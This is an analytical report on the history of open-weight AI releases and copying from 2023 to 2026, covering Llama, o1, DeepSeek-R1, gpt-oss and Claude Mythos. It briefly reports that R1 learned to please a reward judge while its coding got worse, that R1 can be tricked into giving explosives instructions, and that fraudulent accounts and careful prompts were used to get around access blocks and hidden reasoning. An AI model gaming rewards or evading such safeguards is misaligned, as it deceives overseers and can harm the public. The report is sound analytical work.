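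Two Berkeley researchers, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, trained OpenLLaMA on RedPajama's text. Google, which had also provided computing to the students who copied GPT-2, supplied some of the chips, and Stability AI supplied more. By the end of June, Geng and Liu had released models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which anyone could use commercially and which scored about as well as Meta's on most tests.

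LLaMA's weights were already widely available, but developers still made copies of the model because its licence was restrictive. This supports the claim that restrictions provoke copying, but weakens the claim that such copies are dangerous. Criminals did not need OpenLLaMA because they could use the pirated original. The copies mainly helped companies that wanted to stay within the law.

Neither group copied LLaMA's two larger versions. In July 2023 Meta removed the main reason to try by releasing Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free. Meta still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission, and it barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Initiative wrote that month that Llama 2 did not qualify as open source, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained'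 Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*.

### Zuckerberg's case for open release

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and nearly matched the best closed models of the day. Alongside it, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Some of its arguments depend on rivals keeping their models closed, while others would apply to almost any company in Meta's position.

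Three of Zuckerberg's arguments for open release respond to closed rivals. He wrote that it would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He also argued that customers wanted models they could adapt, run on their own machines and keep if a supplier changed its prices or terms. This was an advantage for Llama only because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer it. Finally, he estimated that running Llama's largest version cost about half as much as using a closed model like OpenAI's GPT-4o.

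Meta's other motives were mostly commercial. Meta reaches its users largely through iPhones, and Zuckerberg resented Apple's limits and fees. He did not want to depend on another company's technology again. This motive came from Apple's control of its platform, so it would have existed whatever OpenAI did with GPT-3. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and build tools around it, as they had with Meta's published designs for data-centre equipment, which he said had saved the company billions.

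Publishing was cheap for Meta as well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models and would lose customers if they gave the weights away. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". He added that AI was so competitive that publishing one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

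His safety argument was that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. This is plausible for a bank or an intelligence agency, but less so for a small hospital, which has access to the same model but no staff to use it for defence. We also can't tell from a model's publication how quickly the large institutions will act.

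Closed rivals gave Meta an opening in the market and a good argument for releasing its models openly, but business reasons seem to have been decisive. Meta's later actions are the best evidence for this.

### Meta's change of course

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about AI that surpasses people at everything. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

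The same day, he gave investors a more commercial reason, saying that some models had become too big for most people to run and that Meta wondered whether sharing them was "primarily helping competitors". He denied that his thinking had changed much, saying Meta had never published everything and expected to keep releasing leading open models. Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had allowed for withholding models in 2024, when he said a big enough change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish.

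His two reasons, safety and competition, are the same ones OpenAI gave for GPT-3, and they are just as hard to separate. Rivals' secrecy cannot explain the change, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were keeping their best models closed in July 2025, as they had been a year earlier. If their secrecy had been Meta's main reason for publishing, it would still have applied.

Meta had meanwhile spent heavily on a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI. The division's first large language model, Muse Spark, was closed.

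| Released | Model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Approved researchers |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, then everyone after the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone, with limits on use |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone, with limits on use |
| 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta at first |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone, under what Meta calls a permissive licence |
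| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with limits on free commercial use |

### The American lab that "returned to open weights"

Mozilla (2026) published the first edition of its report on open-source AI on 14 July. In the September edition, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that in the six weeks since the first draft "a major US lab returned to open weights". He did not name the lab in that passage, but it was almost certainly Meta, which released the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) also described Meta's plans as a return to its old strategy. OpenAI had made a similar move with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, before the period Krikorian described.

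When Mozilla published its September edition, Meta's return to open weights consisted of one small model, Muse Glimmer, and a promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Muse Glimmer can run on a laptop and that Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark. Nolan called Muse Spark 1.2 Meta's most advanced model on the market.

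Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion are active at a time. The model therefore needs a lot of memory but much less processing power, and Meta says two linked high-end Apple desktop computers can run it.

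Meta reversed its closed course by releasing the Muse Spark Open weights, but it attached conditions (Chen, 2026). The licence limits commercial use, though Meta says many developers can use the model free of charge. Meta gave the model extra safety training and checked it against the company's own thresholds for severe risks. Users can undo safety training, so the check before release matters more. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them.

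He explained the return in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay dated 10 August. He argued that the worst danger was that a few laboratories would train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and that widely shared AI would let people and institutions check one another. In his example, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. This assumes that defenders act at least as fast as attackers. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

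In the essay, Zuckerberg discussed foreign open models as much as closed American ones. He wanted American open models to be the best in the world and asked the government to remove restrictions on training data that foreign developers don't face. He also defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe", although Llama 2's licence had prohibited distilling that model.

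Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon", although he thought it was dangerous for laboratories to keep powerful models to themselves. He wrote that in AI "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 just over two months after promising them, so it had the model to itself for at least that long.

Nolan suggests that openness may also be a way for Meta to regain momentum and reassure investors, after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits the company's history. Meta published freely while it was trying to catch up, became more cautious when it hoped to lead, and opened up again when it was behind. But it has changed course only a few times, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

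### How much depended on Meta

Meta's choices mattered most in 2023. Several companies had models at least as good as LLaMA, but all kept the weights private. Other groups would probably have released similar models within months if Meta had not. The American start-up MosaicML released a strong 7-billion-parameter model in May 2023, and a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released the 40-billion-parameter Falcon later that month. But both had already seen from LLaMA what a small model trained on a lot of text could do and how much people wanted one.

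Meta's work also continued outside the company. Two of LLaMA's authors left to help found Mistral, a French start-up, which published its first open-weight model that September. RedPajama's dataset and llama.cpp remained available to people outside Meta.

By 2026 the supply of open models no longer depended on Meta, so its retreat did not leave developers short of them. Mozilla reports that in August, open-weight models made up eight of the ten that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so these figures probably overstate how popular open models are in general.

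The provocation claim holds that withholding a model reliably causes others to publish an equivalent. Meta's record does not support this if "reliably" means that every refusal leads to a release. Meta published models when this suited its business and stopped when it no longer did, while its rivals' policies hardly changed. Anyone who expected in 2024 that Meta would always publish alternatives to closed models would have been wrong a year later.

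The claim can still be true of an industry with many capable companies, even if no single company can be relied on to publish an equivalent model. Suppose, for illustration, that each company able to build an equivalent has a 20% chance in any given year of finding it worthwhile to publish one. With two such companies deciding independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 36%. With ten, it is 89%. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the number of capable companies would still matter a great deal. In that case, the number of companies that can afford to build an equivalent would be a better guide to how long a model will stay exclusive than whether its developer has annoyed any of them.

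## OpenAI's o1, American access limits and DeepSeek-R1 (2024–2026)

On 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1, OpenAI pulled ahead of the open models again by announcing o1. Earlier chatbots started their answer straight away, but o1 first writes out a long chain of reasoning. It breaks a problem into steps, checks them, and goes back when an approach fails. Bengio and colleagues call the technique inference-time scaling, because it uses extra computing power when the model answers a question. Just over four months after o1's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that reasoned this way about as well.

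### What was new in o1, and what OpenAI hid

o1's lead over GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, was largest in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best American high-school mathematicians. o1 solved 11.1. On GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, o1 did better than people with doctorates in those subjects. On some writing tasks, however, testers did not prefer the new model to GPT-4o.

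OpenAI withheld o1's weights, as it had GPT-3's, and sold access to o1-preview, an early and weaker version. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to make better use of its chain of thought. It reported that scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. It did not describe the training data, the algorithm or the size of the model.

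OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning from customers, who saw only a summary of it and the final answer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that OpenAI billed customers for the hidden text.

OpenAI's main argument for hiding o1's reasoning was about monitoring. A developer who can read a model's reasoning may notice signs that it is manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it did not want customers to read reasoning that might break them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

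The monitoring argument is partly convincing. DeepSeek later chose to show users the full reasoning and trained it to be readable and inoffensive, which is the trade-off OpenAI wanted to avoid. But the raw reasoning is also the best material for a rival to train a copy on, so safety and commercial interest both favored hiding it. As with GPT-3, outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

Rivals still learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and that more of it worked better.

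### Rebuilding o1 from its answers

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions began work on the day of the announcement. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) complain in *O1 Replication Journey* that o1's training data, design and even its complete outputs were "shrouded in mystery". They did not expect to match o1 with their resources, but they wanted to publish each step of the attempt, including the failures, so that other groups would waste less effort.

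They thought a model should learn from the search for a solution as well as from the solution. For each mathematics problem, they built a tree of possible steps and chose a path that included mistakes before reaching the right answer. A language model then wrote passages that pointed out and corrected each mistake. Trained on only 327 such examples, the group's model did about 8% better on a standard mathematics test than one trained on solutions without mistakes.

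Six weeks later the group reported that it was easier to get solutions from o1 itself. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) started from a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. They trained it on tens of thousands of long solutions obtained through OpenAI's API. Because o1 did not reveal its raw reasoning, they had to word their requests carefully to get these solutions.

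The resulting model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had tuned for mathematics and code. The copy's one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck, so the result suggests that the two were roughly equal at one kind of task.

Copying o1 in this way was cheap. At OpenAI's launch prices, collecting 20,000 answers of 8,000 tokens each, about the length of an AIME answer in these tests, would have cost about $1,900 with o1-mini ($12 per million output tokens) or $9,600 with o1-preview ($60 per million).

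Huang and colleagues thought that many of the groups claiming to have replicated o1 had also trained their models on its answers, but without admitting it. They criticised the practice, arguing that a model trained this way is limited by its teacher and that researchers who rely on the shortcut will not learn to discover new methods. They did not publish the full details of their own distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

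They also tested how this kind of training affects safety. After training on o1's mathematical reasoning, another of Alibaba's models gave safe answers to 86.5% of the questions in one safety test, down from 92%, though it improved slightly on a second test and stayed at 100% on a third. The training examples contained long reasoning but no instruction in when to refuse, so copying a model's abilities through an API does not automatically copy its safeguards.

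### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, started the company in 2023 with the fund's money.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. This base model is a text predictor with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

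DeepSeek first trained this base into an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic. A program checked the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the required layout. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

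DeepSeek then scored each answer against the other answers to the same question, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The score is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and all have the right layout, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct answers and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones, with a limit on the size of each update. A question has no effect if the model gets all 16 answers right or all 16 wrong, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO saves memory and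 computing by omitting that model.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

Guo and colleagues describe this as the model developing its own ways of reasoning, but two facts in their paper qualify that description. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum answer length, which produced a jump in both length and accuracy. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code from the web, so reinforcement learning was partly selecting habits it already had.

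R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages.

1. **First examples.** R1-Zero answered thousands of questions. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable answers, and had people and a language model rewrite them in a natural first-person style. It then trained the base model on them.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek repeated the process it had used for R1-Zero, and added a reward for staying in one language.
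3. **More examples.** The improved model wrote several answers to each of a much larger set of questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model again on the whole set.
4. **Final reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek combined the automatic checks with reward models, which are programs trained to judge how helpful or safe an answer is. It used the helpfulness and safety rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model found ways to please the judge while getting worse at programming.

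DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter version beat o1-mini on every benchmark. Users with a single machine could therefore get much of the benefit without running R1 itself.

### R1's scores and its price

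Guo and colleagues could not easily use o1's API from mainland China, so they took its scores from OpenAI's publications.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces rating, competitive programming | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
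| Aider, editing code in several languages | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in programming contests, but answered fewer factual questions correctly. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Four days after R1's release, the site's ratings, adjusted for style, put R1 level with o1.

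R1 was less well protected. Guo and colleagues rate the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and say that it improves when DeepSeek's filtering system is also running. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. They also acknowledge that people can trick R1 into giving instructions for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such instructions more workable.

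The reinforcement learning and the preparation of examples took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The base model cost about another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

These sums exclude research staff, failed experiments and buying the chips. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people misread the price by comparing the computing cost of one DeepSeek run with the whole budget of an American laboratory. Ben Cottier estimates that the total compute for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, including experiments and failed runs, cost about four times as much as the final run. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, a rough guess for its total compute bill would be around $25 million, which dozens of companies could still afford.

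### Whether o1's secrecy led to R1

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, whereas the public had waited about two years for an equivalent of GPT-3. DeepSeek's history suggests that the short delay had causes other than OpenAI's secrecy. DeepSeek had published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. It also already had a strong base model in development and routinely published its weights.

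o1 probably did affect the timing, by showing that the approach was worth a large investment, much as GPT-3 had for Google and DeepMind. As in that case, the effect came from the announcement, and DeepSeek could have copied o1 sooner if OpenAI had published its weights and method.

The Shanghai group is a better example of people provoked by secrecy, because they said it had provoked them and they started at once. But their best result depended on o1's API and Alibaba's weights, and DeepSeek released something much better two months later.

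### Open-R1, a copy of an open model

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for almost any purpose, but it did not publish the training data or code. Within days, engineers at Hugging Face began trying to recreate both. Their launch post, *Open-R1*, said the recipe behind OpenAI's reasoning models had been "a well kept secret" until DeepSeek explained the main steps.

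TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own "black box" approach motivated the engineers. Elie Bakouch, one of them, complained that other researchers would struggle to replicate R1 or build on it without the dataset, experimental details or intermediate models.

Hugging Face's project page, *Open R1* (2025), sets out three steps. The first was to recreate DeepSeek's small models by training on R1's answers, the second to repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and the third to go from a raw base model to a finished one. Hugging Face marked the first step complete on 26 May 2025, when it released 350,000 checked examples of R1's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 52.7% on the AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's own version, but 89.0% against 93.5% on an easier mathematics test. The page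 does not mark the other two steps complete.

Open-R1 complicates the claim that withholding a model provokes its spread. Its engineers could already download DeepSeek-R1, a model as good as o1, and still wanted to rebuild it, just as other groups had rebuilt Meta's LLaMA. Somebody is likely to try to supply whatever the developer of a famous model leaves out, so it is hard to treat a replication as evidence that withholding the weights was the cause.

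R1's release probably also led to more copying than o1's closure did. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". DeepSeek published its method, made R1's reasoning visible and allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. OpenAI then gained little protection from hiding o1's reasoning, because anyone could learn from R1's.

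### American limits on China

OpenAI withheld o1's weights from everybody, but American policy and company rules put Chinese developers at a further disadvantage.

The US government began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. NVIDIA responded by designing the H800, a version of its best chip that it could still sell there because the connections between chips were slower. The government banned H800 sales to China in 2023. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s and used older A100 chips for its early experiments.

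The controls therefore did not stop a company that already had suitable chips from copying o1, because the reinforcement learning took little hardware by industry standards. They did more to limit how many customers a Chinese company could serve, and this limit also affected its decision to publish.

In 2024, OpenAI decided on its own to block access from China. It had never officially offered its services there, and the Chinese government blocked ChatGPT, but many developers still used OpenAI's models through the API. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that developers in China had been told they would lose access in July. The newsletter *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* says that OpenAI had enforced its rules only lightly until then, and that the warning led Chinese companies to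 compete for the customers losing access. The block took effect on 9 July. OpenAI gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China and other restricted countries, wherever it operates. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said that companies from these countries had been getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also feared that they would use distillation to speed up their own AI work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

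These limits may have encouraged Chinese models more than any decision to withhold weights, because a developer who has lost API access needs a substitute, not just a more convenient version. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ says that the lack of American products in China spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. But the Chinese government was also blocking ChatGPT, so Chinese companies would have had a protected home market anyway. Anthropic's rule came eight months after R1, so it cannot explain R1.

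### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A Chinese company that needs a substitute for OpenAI's models could keep its own model private. Liang explained why DeepSeek didn't in an interview with the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024, two months before o1 was released. He said that closed models give only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting strength was its staff's experience. He said the company lost little by publishing, and that engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work, which helped with hiring. He considered publishing more a matter of culture than of business. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

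In a July 2025 blog post about one of Moonshot's Kimi models, Justin Wong, an engineer at the Chinese company, gave more practical reasons for publishing the model's weights. He wrote that the model would have attracted far less attention as a closed service, and that outside developers had adapted it to new hardware within a day. He also argued that a company that publishes its weights has to make a model that works well for other people, without hidden tricks.

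Neither of them describes publication as revenge on OpenAI. But both had reasons to present their motives favorably, and outsiders offer less flattering explanations.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, offered several explanations in a post on X in July 2026, after Moonshot had announced the much stronger Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Ball was surprised that the Chinese government allowed such releases. He attributed 75% of the explanation to "strategic blindness", meaning that officials don't take the worst risks of AI seriously. He attributed the rest to a shortage of chips for serving customers, which would make open weights an accidental result of American export controls, and to the difficulty of charging for models that are not quite the best.

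There is good evidence for the chip shortage. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A company that cannot serve its customers loses less by letting others run its model. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, since Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and has published far more models than Moonshot.

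Chinese companies may also publish their models because they are behind, which would fit Meta's behaviour. If so, they will publish less as they catch up. A possible early sign came in September 2025, when Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, only as a service. But in 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K3 even though it was close to the American leaders. Customers were paying $0.94 per task for it, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder.

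National policy gives companies a further incentive. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* argues that open releases suited China's long-standing plan to bring AI into industry quickly while gradually building computing capacity. Chinese companies saw from R1 that they could make fast progress with limited resources by publishing and improving on one another's work. Hugging Face hosts most of these models, so it has an interest in this view, but several Chinese laboratories have used DeepSeek's published methods.

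Ball warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that he personally supports open models, and takes his post as a sign of the economic threat such models pose to closed laboratories. If customers can get a nearly equivalent model from any cloud company, OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to recover their training costs. Ball, as an OpenAI employee, has an obvious interest in the subject, but the threat is real whether or not Chinese companies intend it.

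### Accusations of distillation

Soon after R1 came out, journalists reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Doing so would have breached OpenAI's terms and made R1 partly a product of o1 rather than an independent achievement.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the base model's training text contain many answers from OpenAI's models, but say they collected these pages by ordinary web crawling and did not add such text on purpose.

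Sun found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the recipe had shown that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts support DeepSeek's account of its method but can't prove what DeepSeek did, because the company has not published its training data.

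In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. Stanford's Alpaca had needed only 52,000 training examples, so even DeepSeek's exchanges could have been useful. The figures come from Anthropic's own monitoring, and outsiders cannot check which exchanges were used as training data.

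Distillation is hard to prevent because every answer a developer sells through an API is a possible training example, even if the model's weights never leave the company's servers. The developer can forbid distillation in its terms, hide the model's reasoning, limit each account or block whole countries. But Huang and colleagues got round hidden reasoning with careful prompts, and Anthropic says the Chinese companies used false accounts to get round its regional block.

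A copier needs a good model to start from. The Shanghai group's distillation worked because Alibaba had already published a strong mathematics model, and a weak one would have gained much less from the same answers. So a closed model's API and somebody else's open weights help a copier more together than either does alone. Distillation also doesn't make the copy better than the model it learns from, so a company that wants to lead has to do its own research.

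In 2026 the argument moved from blame to regulation. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) describes a renewed dispute, after Kimi K3, over whether unauthorised distillation justifies US government restrictions on open-weight models. The article opposes such restrictions because they would affect many people who had copied nothing, including American companies that use Chinese weights.

### China's draft export controls

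China's government could also reduce the supply of open models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not those that offer access through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

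Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft would not affect existing models such as R1, and it would require a simpler licence for new open releases than for other exports, though the government could still refuse one. American users have come to rely on Chinese companies for open counterparts to closed American models, and under these rules the supply of new ones would depend partly on officials in Beijing. The draft also treats misuse as a reason for control, which weakens Ball's claim of strategic blindness, at least as a description of policy since October.

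### OpenAI's gpt-oss

R1 also changed OpenAI's policy. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue was not its highest priority.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre GPU. Its performance came close to that of o4-mini, a closed reasoning model OpenAI had released in April. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters and runs on a good laptop. Anyone may use, modify and sell them. OpenAI did not publish the training data.

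OpenAI did let users see the raw reasoning, which it had hidden in o1. It said it had not trained the reasoning to be inoffensive, so that researchers could monitor it, and advised developers not to show it directly to customers. Rivals could now read the full reasoning of an OpenAI model close to o4-mini's level.

OpenAI presented the release partly as a way to give the world an American alternative based on democratic values, though it kept its best models closed. It was responding to open releases rather than to a withheld model. Chinese companies had already made strong models available to everyone, so keeping a model of similar quality private would have protected little and lost OpenAI the developers who wanted to run models themselves.

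The same reasoning shaped OpenAI's safety tests. To simulate an attacker, its researchers trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Even then, it did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. They also compared it with existing open models, most of them Chinese, and concluded that it might add slightly to what those models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much. Under this comparison, a new open model becomes easier to justify as existing ones get stronger.

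## Claude Mythos and the open-weight models of 2026

OpenAI could defend releasing gpt-oss by pointing to open models that were already nearly as capable. Anthropic could not make that comparison in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it believed could break into software better than any other AI. OpenAI had withheld the weights of GPT-3 and o1 but sold access to both. Anthropic did not give most of its paying customers access to Mythos Preview, so in this respect the case resembles GPT-2 more than any model in between.

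### The limited release in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

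Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

In the system card, a safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release of Mythos Preview because of the large increase in capabilities. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

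Anthropic wrote that such abilities would spread before long, perhaps to people who would not handle them carefully, and that it wanted defenders to start work first. According to AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* (2026), Anthropic estimated that other laboratories would need 6 to 18 months to catch up. Anthropic also hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

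This reasoning is easier to believe than OpenAI's reasons for closing GPT-3, because Anthropic was turning away customers instead of gaining them. Anthropic may still have had commercial reasons. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as the model that followed it, and a company short of computing power loses less by serving only a few customers. Anthropic also got a great deal of publicity. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the security risks were credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

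### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model before its release, partly with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small practice system. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

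AISI also built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

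AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available, did so in three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports the length of the security tasks that models can do reliably, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin. However, AISI had only six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, so the tests were too easy to show how far ahead of the trend it was.

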